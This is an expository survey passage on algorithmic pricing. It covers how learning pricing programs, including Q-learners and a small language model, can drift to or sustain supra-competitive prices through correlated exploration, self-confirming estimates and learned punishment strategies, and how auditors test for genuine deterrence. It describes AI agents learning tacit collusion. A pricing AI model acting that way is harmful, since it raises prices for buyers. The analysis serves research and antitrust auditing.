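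Sellers can run correlated experiments without planning to. Light and Wang point out that marketplaces limit how often software may update prices, which pushes updates into common time slots. They cite evidence that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night. They also note that many sellers use the same outside pricing service.

Suppose two sellers share software that sends a signal in half of the periods. Each seller tests a higher price with probability 90% when the signal is on and 10% when it is off, so each tests it half the time overall. Seller 2 then charges its higher price in 82% of the periods in which seller 1 does, and in 18% of the others. The difference, 0.64, is b, and in the linear market the price settles at 1.86.

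Including the rival's price in the regression removes the bias, even if the tests remain correlated. With more than two sellers, including only some rivals' prices can make the bias negative. Suppose two small sellers both track a large one but not each other. If the small sellers' tests have a correlation of 0.7 with the large seller's and 0.3 with each other, b between them is (0.3 − 0.7²)/(1 − 0.7²) = −0.37. Light and Wang show that prices can fall below the competitive level in such a market, so an auditor cannot tell from correlated tests alone which way prices have moved.

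Two other papers, described here as Baek and colleagues summarize them, find related causes in linear markets. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Lin and Sarıtaç, 2025) derives a condition under which sellers that leave rivals' prices out of their demand models still reach the competitive price, and shows that correlated exploration or unequal reaction speeds can raise prices. *Driven to Collusion* (Yang, Gao and Wang, 2026) finds that sellers that test prices independently reach the competitive price unless they also imitate each other's prices.

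### Prices that confirm themselves

Cooper and colleagues had already shown that high prices can persist when sellers do not experiment at all. Suppose both sellers in the linear market charged 2.0 in one period and 2.2 in the next. Each sold 1.30 and then 1.18 units, so each fits the line q = 2.5 − 0.6p and charges 2.083. Each then sells 1.25 units, exactly the amount on the line, so neither revises its estimate and both keep charging 2.083, which is the monopoly price.

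A different history can keep prices below the competitive level. If seller 1 charged 1.2 and then 1.3, while seller 2 charged 1.3 and then 1.2, each fits q = 3.5 − 1.4p and charges 1.25. Sales at that price again match the line. Cooper and colleagues also constructed three-period histories after which prices between these two extremes stay fixed.

The result shows which prices can persist once sellers reach them, but not which ones sellers are likely to reach, because someone has to choose the history that leads to each price.

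### Exploring once, then optimising

Baek and colleagues assume a more natural price history. Each seller first charges independent random prices around some average, as a firm might have done before it bought the software. After this exploration phase, the seller refits its demand curve every period to all its past prices and sales, then charges the best price according to that curve. It no longer deliberately tests other prices.

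The ODE method then predicts where prices go, as long as both phases are long. The differential equation tracks each seller's average past price, U, and the accumulated variances and covariance of the two sellers' prices, V. In the linear market, seller 1's price at any moment is

P1 = [2.5 + 0.4(U2 − bU1)] / [2(1 − 0.4b)], where b = V12/V11.

The averages and the covariance follow

dU1/dτ = (P1 − U1)/τ and dV12/dτ = (P1 − U1)(P2 − U2),

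where τ is the length of the whole history divided by the length of the exploration phase. If b is zero, the price formula gives 1.25 + 0.2U2, the best reply to the rival's average price. But b increases whenever both sellers charge less than their own past averages, or both charge more.

Suppose both sellers tested prices around 1.9. Their tests were independent, so b starts near zero and each seller first charges about 1.63. Both prices are then well below their past averages, which makes b positive. This flattens the fitted curves, so the sellers raise their prices again. If the tests were very small, prices end at about 1.9, with b at 0.71.

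Starting below the competitive price can lead to even higher prices. Two sellers that explored around 1.4 first move up to about 1.53. Moving up together raises b, which raises their prices further. With very small original tests, b approaches 1 and both sellers end at the monopoly price of 2.083. Baek and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small tests and a long optimising phase, sellers who explore around the same average price stay there if it is between the competitive and monopoly prices, and otherwise go to the monopoly price. Larger original tests bring the final price closer to the competitive one, because they add independent variation that lowers b.

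The main theorem requires only that both sellers explore around average prices above their best replies to each other's average, or both below, so the two averages need not be equal. Baek and colleagues call these two regions best-response cones. In the linear market, averages of 1.9 and 1.7 qualify because the best replies are 1.59 and 1.63, but averages of 1.9 and 1.6 do not, because the second seller's average is then below its best reply of 1.63. If two sellers draw their averages independently from the same band around the competitive price, the averages fall in one of the cones at least 40% of the time. Prices stay above the competitive level throughout if the sellers start in the upper cone, and rise above it after some time if they start in the lower one.

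The proof depends on showing that the sellers keep moving their prices in the same direction. Suppose both prices are below their past averages and seller 1's price rises until it equals its average. A new observation then leaves seller 1's fitted slope unchanged. But seller 2's average price is still falling, which reduces seller 1's sales and lowers the best price on its fitted curve. Seller 1's price therefore cannot cross its average, and the covariance never falls.

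Chance still affects where prices end up when the exploration phase is short. Baek and colleagues simulated a market with a competitive price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1, in which each seller explored prices around 0.66 for 100 periods. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price, and the rest ended near the monopoly price.

They also simulated the rental market of central Boston, using 801 representative homes and published estimates of what tenants value. They treated each home as a separate firm and set its costs so that the observed rents were competitive. Monopoly rents were then typically 24–26% higher. After 50 periods of exploration and 450 of optimising, the median rent was above the competitive level for most of the starting rents tested, from 20% below that level to 30% above it. The effect was weakest when the rents explored were close to competitive levels.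 Most of the increase came within the first 50 periods of optimising, which would be about a year if landlords changed rents weekly.

This simulation shows that the mechanism doesn't depend on linear demand or identical sellers. Baek and colleagues assumed that the observed Boston rents were competitive, so the simulation isn't evidence that those rents are too high. All the homes also followed the same schedule, with equally long exploration phases and the same amount of random price variation.

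### Exploring forever

In Wu and Zeevi's model, sellers keep adding random tests to their prices, and the outcome depends on whether these tests shrink over time. If their size stays constant, prices before the tests are added converge to the competitive price. The proof requires the tests to be large compared with the bias, but prices also converged in 18 simulated markets that fell far short of this condition. The squared distance from the competitive price was roughly inversely proportional to the number of periods, so halving the distance took four times as many periods.

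If the tests fade, each seller's average price still settles, but at a level that can differ from run to run. Wu and Zeevi simulated two sellers in the linear market for 10,000 periods, with test variance inversely proportional to the square root of time. One run ended near the competitive price, another near the monopoly price and a third in between. An auditor who had seen only the first run would have wrongly concluded that the software leads to competitive prices.

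Constant and fading tests differ in how far prices must move together to keep b positive. Independent tests push b towards zero because they add to the variance of each seller's price but not to the covariance. To hold b at 0.5, both prices must keep deviating from their past averages in the same direction, by about as much as a typical test. With constant tests, the averages would then move in steps proportional to 1/n, which have an infinite sum, so they would drift without limit. The limits on prices prevent this, so b falls to zero. With fading tests, ever smaller joint movements are enough, and the total drift can be finite.

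This also reconciles Wu and Zeevi with Baek and colleagues. The sellers in both papers fit the same demand curve and make the same error, but in Baek and colleagues' model they stop testing prices independently, and the joint price movements that follow can dominate the data. Both papers imply that independent testing removes the bias only if it continues on a large enough scale.

### Would sellers keep exploring?

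Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers have a reason to explore more. If one seller varies its price far more than its rival does, its b falls to nearly zero and it learns the correct best reply, while the rival's b can remain positive. In the linear market, if seller 1's b is 0 and seller 2's is 0.5, prices settle at 1.599 for seller 1 and 1.744 for seller 2, and profits at 2.56 and 2.43. Seller 2 could earn 2.46 by charging its best reply, so it also has a reason to explore more. Wu and Zeevi expect this rivalry to continue until both sellers explore at a constant rate.

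Continual price tests with a variance of 0.05 reduce a seller's profit by 0.05 per period in the linear market, so sellers that leave out the rival's price end up earning slightly less than the competitive profit. A seller that includes the rival's price can learn the true demand curve with tests that fade over time, without this lasting loss. In a simulated market with a stronger cross-price effect of 0.6, a seller that included its rival's price earned the competitive profit of 3.19 per period, while the rival, which left out the other seller's price, earned 3.09. Wu and Zeevi therefore conclude that modelling the rival is the better choice whatever the rival does, and that two sellers who both do so reach the competitive price.

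This conclusion assumes that sellers who leave out the rival's price keep experimenting forever. If their experiments fade and both settle at a price of 1.9 in the linear market, each earns 2.58, more than the 2.44 that two better-informed sellers would earn. Wu and Zeevi reply that such outcomes are fragile, because high prices largely disappeared in their simulations when one seller experimented much more than the other. Light and Wang doubt that sellers could choose their experiments strategically, because a seller would need to know the demand curves and how its rivals experiment. They also find that experimenting more can raise or lower a seller's revenue, even in simple two-seller markets. The rivalry that Wu and Zeevi describe is therefore plausible for firms that review their software's performance closely, but it seems unsafe to assume it for every small seller using a standard tool.

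Better information can also raise prices slightly. Suppose seller 2 could predict seller 1's next price exactly, including the random test, and always charged the best reply. Seller 2's price would rise by 0.2 for each one-unit rise in seller 1's, so b in seller 1's fitted curve would be 0.2. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices then converge to those of a market in which seller 1 commits to a price first. In the linear market, those prices are 1.630 and 1.576, the same as when one seller fixes its price against a learner.

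### Escapes from the competitive price

Even constant, independent exploration does not always keep prices near the competitive level. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) studies sellers who know their own demand curves and see each other's prices. Each seller regresses its rival's past prices on its own and treats the slope b as the rival's response to its price. In the linear market, this leads to the same price formula as in the model of Baek and colleagues, so a seller that observes its rival but mistakes correlation for a response makes the same error as one that leaves the rival out.

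Because the tests are independent, b should be zero, and the competitive price is the only stable resting point. Cho and Williams prove that prices converge to it with probability 1 if sellers weight all past data equally. In their simulations, sellers instead gave each new observation a constant weight of 1%, in a market with a competitive price of 0.77 and a monopoly price of 1.67. Prices stayed near 0.77 for long stretches, but occasionally both jumped almost to the monopoly level within a few periods. Prices stayed there for a while, until one seller cut its price and the other followed later. Average profit was 0.680 per period, compared with 0.591 for sellers who treated the rival's price as a constant and 0.833 at the monopoly price.

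A jump starts when the two sellers' independent tests happen to agree for several periods. Each seller's estimate of b rises, so both raise their prices. The new prices are far from the earlier ones, so they have a large effect on the regression and raise the estimates again. This continues until the estimates are close to 1. Prices then stop rising, the independent tests again account for most of the variation, and the estimates gradually fall back towards zero.

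Cho and Williams use large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events, to work out how often this happens. They give each sequence of chance events a score, which is higher for less likely sequences, and find the lowest-scoring sequence that moves prices away from the resting point. If its score is S, the typical wait for an escape grows roughly like exp(S/λ), where λ is the weight on new data. With an invented S of 0.05, halving λ from 0.01 to 0.005 raises exp(S/λ) from about 150 to about 22,000.

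The sellers need little luck to escape the competitive price here, because they need it only at the start. Close to that price, their prices drift back on average, but a little further away they drift towards the monopoly price. Smaller price tests make escapes easier by shrinking the region in which prices return. Sellers who treat the rival's price as a constant have no such feedback, and smaller tests make large price movements rarer for them.

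The ODE method follows only the average motion, so it misses these escapes. A theorem that assumes ever smaller steps can correctly predict the competitive price even though a program with constant steps repeatedly visits the monopoly price. Firms might prefer constant steps in a changing market. Wu and Zeevi's sellers weight all past data equally, so any escapes should become rarer as their records grow, but a version that discarded old data would lack this protection. To apply a convergence theorem to real software, an auditor would need to know its step size and how far prices can stray before the average motion stops pulling them back. For gradient learners with independent tests in the linear market, the average motion leads back to the competitive price from any starting point.

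## What changes when algorithms remember past prices and value future profit

The Q-learning programs that kept prices high and the gradient learners that reached the competitive price used different learning rules. The Q-learning programs also remembered past prices and counted later profit, while the gradient learners did neither. A gradient learner could do both by adjusting a whole strategy, a plan for what to charge after each possible recent history. So whether prices stay high may depend less on the learning rule than on what the program remembers and what it is set to maximise.

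### How much patience a high price needs

Suppose both sellers in the linear market follow the grim trigger. They charge the monopoly price of 2.083 until someone deviates, and the competitive price of 1.5625 forever after. A seller that never deviates earns 2.604 per period. The most profitable cut, to 1.667, earns 2.778 once and 2.441 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, staying at 2.083 is at least as profitable if

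2.604/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.778 + 2.441 × δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (2.778 − 2.604)/(2.778 − 2.441), or about 0.52.

This is a case of the general condition in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), that collusion lasts when the losses from punishment outweigh the gains from deviating. Sustaining a lower price requires less patience. A shared price of 1.9 can be sustained with a discount factor of only 0.34, and the required factor falls to zero as the price approaches the competitive level of 1.5625. This happens because the gain from the best price cut shrinks with the square of the distance from the competitive price, while the loss from punishment shrinks roughly in proportion to that distance. In the standard logit market, sustaining the monopoly price requires a discount factor of about 0.39.

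Real firms easily meet these thresholds. At a yearly interest rate of 10%, a firm that changes its prices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9997. But the program's behavior depends on the discount factor in its update rule, and a firm that values future profit may well run software that counts only today's profit.

### Memory without foresight, and foresight without memory

The grim trigger requires memory, because a seller has to know that someone deviated. It also requires foresight, because a threat deters only a seller that cares about later profit. Nisan and Zerah showed that two programs still end up competing even if each runs a separate copy of a simple learner for each pair of last period's prices. Suppose the only prices are 1.5625 and 2.083, and consider the copy used after both sellers charged 2.083. The low price earns 2.77 instead of 2.60 if the rival charges the high price,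 and 2.44 instead of 2.17 if the rival charges the low one, so that copy learns to charge the low price. Every other copy faces the same profits and also learns to charge the low price. The program has the memory needed to punish a price cut, but its copies ignore later profit, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them from cutting.

Nisan and Zerah compare such programs to children who fail the "marshmallow test" by eating one sweet now instead of waiting to get more. They say the main limitation of their theorem is that it does not cover "sufficiently clever" programs, which can wait.

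Valuing future profit without remembering past prices doesn't help sellers collude either. A stateless Q-learning program has only one row in its table, so it adds the same future value to today's profit whatever price it charges. That value cannot change which price looks best, so any high prices must come from something else, such as linked estimation errors.

Regret guarantees differ in a similar way. Unlike external and swap regret, policy regret measures how much more the seller would have earned from a different policy if the rival had reacted to it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) classifies the outcomes that low policy regret allows as collusion and considers algorithms with low policy regret problematic for pricing. An algorithm that earns its owner more by anticipating rivals' reactions may therefore be worse for buyers.

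Programs with both memory and foresight can still compete. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, study firms that choose how much to produce in a market where the price adjusts gradually. Each firm ignores its rivals and fits a linear model that predicts the next price from the current price and its own output. It then computes the output rule that maximises its discounted profit. Between updates, it keeps this rule fixed but adds small, independent experimental changes to its output, which shrink over time.

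Although every firm's model leaves out its rivals, the rules converge to the Nash equilibrium that fully informed firms would reach in this dynamic market. The fitted line captures how the rivals' fixed rules affect the price, so each firm eventually computes a nearly correct best reply. The proof requires the equilibrium to be stable, and in simulations where it was not, the firms' rules kept oscillating. Each rule also makes output a linear function of the current price, which gives firms little ability to respond to a deviation with a separate price war. How a program can use its memory therefore matters, as well as how much it remembers.

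### How Q-learning can move from competition to cooperation

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves that Q-learning programs that start out competing can learn a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". In pricing terms, a Pavlov seller charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price if they charged different ones. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one.

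The punishment lasts only one period, so it deters a price cut only if the gain from the cut is smaller than the discount factor δ times the profit lost in that period. With prices of 1.5625 and 2.083, the gain and the loss are both 0.163, so no discount factor below 1 is enough. With a high price of 1.9, the gain is 0.068 and the loss is 0.143, so any discount factor above 0.48 is enough.

The simplest version of the theorem has no exploration, and both sellers use the same table. The result depends on the starting entries, which must be optimistic but not too optimistic. Suppose the two prices are 1.5625 and 1.9, the discount factor is 0.6 and both sellers begin at the low price. These made-up entries meet the conditions:

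| Price both sellers charged last period | Entry for 1.5625 | Entry for 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5625 | 6.30 | 6.20 |
| 1.9 | 6.50 | 6.40 |

At first, both programs keep charging 1.5625 because its entry, 6.30, is the higher one in the first row. But charging that price forever is worth only 2.44/0.4 = 6.10, so the entry falls. Once it drops below 6.20, both programs switch to 1.9. In the next period they use the second row, where the low price has the higher entry, 6.50, so they return to 1.5625. While they alternate, the 6.50 entry falls towards 6.24. Once it drops below 6.40, both programs stay at 1.9 permanently.

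The entries for 1.9 must start within fairly narrow ranges, which in this example are 6.10 to 6.24 in the first row and 6.24 to 6.46 in the second. Bertrand and colleagues found that programs did not reach Pavlov when their starting values broke any one of the conditions.

In this version of the theorem, the programs never learn to punish. Two sellers with the same table and no exploration always charge the same price, so neither ever observes what happens after one undercuts the other. The rows for unequal prices favour the low price from the start, and the programs never update them. A second theorem adds exploration and shows that, if exploration and the learning rate are both small, the programs very probably reach Pavlov or the alternating pattern. The proof shows that random prices are too rare to change the rows for unequal prices much. Pavlov's punishment therefore comes from the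 starting table, although it is rational when δ is high enough, so further learning can confirm it.

In simulations, programs that chose their less preferred action 20% of the time never cooperated. A neural-network version trained first against a random opponent and then against itself learned to play Pavlov after about 6,000 training steps. Cooperation is much easier to sustain in the game these simulations used than in the linear market, because Pavlov's punishment is enough to deter defection at any discount factor above 0.125. Bertrand and colleagues call the shared table the main limitation of their proofs. They cite simulations by Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn in which programs with separate tables switched between strategies but still mostly played Pavlov.

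### What learning can sustain

Pavlov and the grim trigger are two of many strategies that patient sellers could use. The folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games, is roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average profits that give each player more than it could secure if the others tried to hold its profit down.

In the linear market, with prices limited to between 0.5 and 2.5, the worst a rival can do to a seller is charge 0.5. The seller's best reply is to charge 1.35, which earns a profit of 1.82. Two patient sellers could therefore sustain any shared price from about 0.95 to 2.5, since both would earn more than 1.82. This range includes the monopoly and competitive prices, as well as prices well below the competitive one.

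Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that learning programs can settle on almost any of these outcomes. The programs remember a fixed number of past periods, value later profit and choose from a finite list of prices. For each outcome, the proof constructs a strategy with a normal phase, a punishment phase after any deviation and a return to normal. The punishment lasts one period longer than necessary, so that every deviation causes a definite loss.

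The result covers Q-learning and a family of gradient-type methods. These gradient learners adjust the probability of using each strategy according to the discounted profit it earns over a whole run of the market. Suppose each seller in the linear market chooses either the grim trigger that starts at 2.083 or a constant price of 1.5625. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average profits per period, weighted by the discount factor, are as follows.

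| Seller's strategy | Rival uses the grim trigger | Rival always charges 1.5625 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.604 | 2.428 |
| Always 1.5625 | 2.458 | 2.441 |

The grim trigger earns more on average if the rival uses it with a probability above about 8.5%. Two gradient learners move towards the monopoly price if both start above this threshold, and towards the competitive price if both start below it. With a discount factor of 0.6, the threshold rises to 77%. Following the gradient of profit therefore doesn't ensure competition when the learners are adjusting strategies with memory. A real program would have many more strategies to choose from, including cheating later, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism.

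Both theorems of Askenazi-Golan and colleagues are local, meaning they apply when learning starts close to the target. For Q-learning, the starting table must be near the one the target strategy would produce. If the learning steps are also small enough, the program's preferred prices will very probably never change. With the two prices above, the grim trigger and a discount factor of 0.95, the table entry is 52.08 for staying at 2.083 and 49.15 for cutting, so small errors cannot reverse the order. But a table that favours 1.5625 in every row is also stable. The theorem shows that both outcomes can last, but it doesn't give the probability that a program starting from random prices will reach either.

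Askenazi-Golan and colleagues acknowledge this by leaving for future work the size of each outcome's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. Their proof therefore does not establish their conclusion that standard algorithms are "prone to discover" these equilibria.

Clemens Possnig's *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (2024) applies the ODE method to strategies instead of prices, in a market where firms choose quantities. If programs condition only on last period's market price, they can learn the competitive outcome. According to the abstract of the 2023 version, programs with richer information, under certain conditions, reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability and never converge to the competitive one. The competitive outcome is still an equilibrium in that case, but learning moves away from it.

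Álvaro Cartea and colleagues proved a folk theorem for another kind of learner, smooth fictitious play, in repeated potential games. Each player uses the others' past actions to estimate how they behave, then chooses a nearly optimal reply with some randomness. The linear market is a potential game in each period, but the guarantee this gives for gradient learners that adjust only a price doesn't extend to programs that learn strategies for the repeated market.

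### Which outcome lasts longest

When several outcomes are stable, rare random changes can move programs from one to another. Economists call an outcome stochastically stable if programs still spend a positive share of their time there as these changes become ever rarer. Zhang Xu and Wei Zhao prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) that only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable for memoryless Q-learning in a two-price market.

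Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach the opposite result for programs with memory and foresight. Each firm holds a belief about its rivals' strategies and uses a nearly optimal reply. All firms keep their strategies fixed for a long stretch of periods. A firm may then test whether its belief fits what it observed, and if the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the firm still replaces it with probability

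ξ^f,

where ξ is a small number and f increases with the profit the firm expects. A firm that is doing well therefore experiments less.

This favours collusion when f is average profit per period, because firms then replace correct beliefs less often when they earn more. In the linear market with ξ = 0.01, a firm replaces a correct belief about once in 76,000 tests at the competitive outcome and about once in 162,000 at the monopoly outcome. With ξ at one ten-billionth, it does so 42 times as often at the competitive outcome as at the monopoly outcome, and the ratio keeps growing as ξ shrinks. In the limit, firms spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria where the firm with the lowest profit earns as much as possible.

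Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose quantities. They prove that every stochastically stable outcome gives even the least profitable firm more than the lowest profit any firm earns under competition. With identical firms, profits can come as close to the monopoly level as one likes. The main conditions are:

- Some combination of outputs earns every firm more than competition does.
- Firms are patient enough.
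- Firms see each other's outputs with little error.
- Firms remember enough periods for punishment to outweigh the gain from cheating.
- All firms use the same function f, and the parameters of the learning rule are suitably chosen.

A short memory can be enough to deter price cuts. In the linear pricing market, a seller gains 0.174 from the most profitable price cut from 2.083 and loses 0.163 in each period of punishment, so two periods are enough to deter very patient sellers. Longer memory never reduces the lowest expected profit among the firms at the selected outcome, because a program can always ignore the extra history.

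Wang and Wu call collusion "inevitable" under these conditions, but the conditions are demanding. Firms must know enough about the market to calculate best replies, and they must coordinate when to hold their strategies fixed and when to restart the market to collect data. The result also describes a limit that may be very far away. With ξ at one ten-billionth, a firm at the competitive outcome would replace a correct belief only about once in 10²⁴ tests. The rule also favors collusion by making firms experiment less when profits are high. Managers may plausibly behave this way, since few overhaul pricing software that is earning well, but the Q-learning programs in the main experiments don't explore like this.

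*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) offers an explanation for cooperation among Q-learners that remember one period, and it doesn't depend on exploration dying out. It attributes cooperation to how well each equilibrium withstands the constant noise from learning and exploration. If this explanation is right, buyers' losses depend both on whether a collusive strategy exists and on how quickly it recovers from that noise.

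### Finding collusion and keeping it

In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) study experimentally how reaching a collusive strategy differs from maintaining one. They used the standard logit market with 33 possible prices. Their first program was a small language model trained by policy gradient, which makes the model more likely to repeat prices that were followed by high profit. It didn't learn to collude, so they added a Q-learning table that used the rough range of each seller's last price and largely determined the program's next price.

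The main experiment ran four of these combined programs in 16 parallel markets for 8,000 rounds. In some runs each program kept the same rival throughout, and in others the researchers reshuffled the pairs at random, on average every 50 rounds. The researchers also varied whether programs could see their rival's prices and whether programs could send messages, which made eight conditions with five runs each.

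Keeping the same rival raised the profit gain by 0.27 on average over training, and the effect appeared in all 20 comparisons. The effect did not require punishment, since it also appeared when programs couldn't see their rival's prices and so couldn't respond to a cut. In that case, the profit gain was 0.53 with a permanent rival and 0.23 with changing ones. Arslan and colleagues found partial support for linked estimation errors as the cause.

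Memory of the rival's prices mattered more in longer runs. After a million rounds with the Q-learning table alone, programs that could see their rival's prices had an average profit gain of 0.86 with a permanent rival and 0.79 with changing ones. Programs that could not see those prices reached 0.65 with a permanent rival but only 0.06 with changing ones. Seeing prices let programs keep profits high even when their rivals changed.

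To test policy gradient on its own, the researchers removed the table and ran the language model for 4,000 rounds with rivals' prices visible. They examined 48 points, each a pair of programs at one stage of training. A point counted as collusive if the profit gain exceeded 0.6, both firms shared in it fairly evenly, and the rival usually responded to a forced price cut by lowering its own price and then raising it again. None of the 48 points qualified. In a simpler simulation without a language model, none of the 265 points qualified either, even when the program could see the relevant past prices directly. Q-learning on the same table did reach collusive points, so the market itself didn't prevent collusion.

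The results changed when the researchers installed a collusive strategy at the start. A policy-gradient program kept the strategy at all 80 points tested, across five random seeds, if its policy was sharp, meaning it almost always chose its preferred price. With a soft policy, which spreads its choices more widely, it lost the strategy in all five seeds, probably because random price changes keep triggering the punishment. If two sellers each stray from the agreed price in 5% of periods, someone deviates about once every ten periods, and holding a high price becomes much less profitable. The language model trained alone also lost the strategy within 250 rounds, while the version with a Q-learning table kept it at 28 of 30 points despite exploring.

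This pattern fits the local theorems, which guarantee only that gradient-type learning preserves a collusive strategy when it starts close enough to one. It also means that the learning rule affects whether programs find collusion, even though both kinds of rule can maintain it. Arslan and colleagues limit their negative result to the training budgets and settings they tried, so longer or different training by policy gradient might still find a collusive strategy. Even if it doesn't, a firm's supplier could have already trained the software against a copy of itself in a simulated market, and the program could then start with a collusive strategy that it would never have found by learning from real sales.

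## Whether Q-learning agents really punish price cuts

A collusive strategy keeps prices high only if the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues forced one Q-learning program to cut its price, saw prices fall and then recover, and concluded that the programs had learned such a response. Later researchers have reproduced this price path many times, but they disagree about whether it shows a threat to punish price cuts.

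### What a punishment has to achieve

In repeated-game theory, the simplest punishment is the grim trigger, which James Friedman analysed. Dilip Abreu later showed how sellers could use punishments harsher than a return to the competitive price. Suppose both sellers in the linear market must charge 1.2 for a while after a price cut. Each then earns 2.14 per period but could earn 2.22 by charging 1.49 instead, so neither wants to charge 1.2. Abreu's solution is to restart the punishment whenever a seller deviates from it.

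Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this theory to require that strategies respond to departures from a prescribed price path and that the response make departing unprofitable.

A low price after a rival's cut does not by itself show punishment. In the linear market, a seller that always charges the best reply to its rival's last price lowers its own price by 0.2 for every 1 the rival cuts, because it faces less demand. Arslan and colleagues subtract this ordinary competitive reaction before they count a response as punishment. In their experiments, it made up a third to a half of the raw response, even when counting only cases where the responding seller could observe the cut.

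### The same price path without deterrence

In *Artificial Collusion*, Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel construct two strategies that produce the fall and recovery even though one seller could undercut forever without any response. Their example also works in the linear market with prices of 1.5625 and 1.9:

- Seller 1 charges 1.9 unless, in the last period, it charged the low price and seller 2 charged the high one.
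- Seller 2 charges 1.9 unless, in the last period, it charged the high price and seller 1 charged the low one.

Suppose both sellers start at 1.9 and an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price. Both charge 1.5625 in the next period, then return to 1.9. As with Pavlov at these prices, the cut is unprofitable if seller 1's discount factor is above 0.48. But seller 1 keeps charging 1.9 if seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could earn 0.068 more in every period. Forcing a cut on seller 2 as well would reveal that seller 1 doesn't punish it. But a general test has to cover every possible deviation, including those that last several periods.

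With two prices there are only 256 possible pairs of strategies, so den Boer and colleagues could check them all. The two prices were the competitive and monopoly prices of the standard logit market. Depending on patience and exploration, there are up to three equilibria: both sellers always charge the low price, both use the grim trigger, or both use Pavlov. In 1,000 training runs, 41% ended at Pavlov, 2.4% at the grim trigger and 3.6% at the low price. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so collusive equilibria cannot account for all the high prices. Making exploration fade a hundred times more slowly raised the share of runs ending in a collusive equilibrium only to 55%.

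This standard is strict because it requires a best reply after every pair of past prices, including pairs the programs no longer charge. The results also show that some Q-learning programs learn real punishments in simple markets. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) supports this with another market, simple enough that researchers can read the strategies directly. Q-learning programs in that market learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones learned Pavlov.

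### An audit with learning switched off

With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, too many to check. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead trained their 1,024 pairs for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration and tested the resulting policies. After one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell by 0.30 on average. In 98% of pairs, both prices returned to their earlier levels, typically within about five periods.

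The researchers then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its own price in response, to about 1.51 on average, and the same recovery followed. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported price wars after price rises. It also reported that programs can settle on outcomes worse than competition and penalise departures from them.

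Sellers don't need to deter price rises. In the linear market, a seller that raises its price from 1.9 to 2.083 while its rival's price stays the same loses 0.13, and the rival gains 0.14. Calvano and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023) that the grim trigger also punishes price rises. They are right, so the finding does not rule out punishment, but they admit it is puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

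The recovery is also weak evidence. Two frozen programs always respond in the same way to the same pair of past prices, so from any of the 225 possible price pairs they must end up at fixed prices or in a cycle. For 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of programs (89%), every starting point led to the same fixed prices or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Training did make recovery more likely and faster. Trained pairs returned to their earlier prices in 99% of trials and took 5 periods, compared with 70% and 14 periods for pairs with randomly filled tables.

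Ending up at the same prices from every starting point isn't evidence against punishment either. Two Pavlov sellers always return to the high price, and Pavlov deters undercutting if the sellers are patient enough.

In another test, each trained program faced a scripted rival that used the grim trigger and began at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of the programs undercut it and set off permanent competition. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso infer that the programs have no working model of an opponent. A less damaging explanation is that the rival's starting price was unfamiliar to many of them, in which case the test shows only that their strategies don't transfer. The programs' reactions to a rival's price also correlated only weakly with one-period best replies (0.18 on average). This is hard to interpret, because a seller that punishes often gives up some short-run profit.

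The tables were large enough to hold a punishment strategy. The researchers filled in two tables by hand, using the same 225 states and 15 prices, and both worked as designed. One charged the competitive price whenever the rival had undercut in the previous period. The other punished an undercut permanently, using its own low price from the previous period as a record that the punishment had begun.

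Learning algorithms can fail to find a useful punishment even when the reward for finding it is substantial. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), programs that valued later profit faced a scripted rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price. If a program responded with a low enough price, the rival stopped for ten periods. Responding this way once cost 27% of a period's competitive profit, but doing so after every undercut earned 5% more over 16 periods than the best alternative responses. The programs lowered their prices after being undercut, but at most 1% of their responses were low enough to stop the rival, and it undercut them about seven times in each 16-period run.

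### Which price cuts would pay

The most important test is whether undercutting would have been profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured this in two ways and got opposite results.

They first repeated Calvano and colleagues' calculation, in which a program makes the most profitable one-period price cut and then returns to its learned strategy. On average, the program gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later, after discounting. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

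They then held one program's strategy fixed and used dynamic programming to calculate the other's best reply, the most profitable plan when it can choose any price in every later period. This calculation finds the value of each of the 225 states and accounts for all the rival's reactions. Switching to the best reply raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

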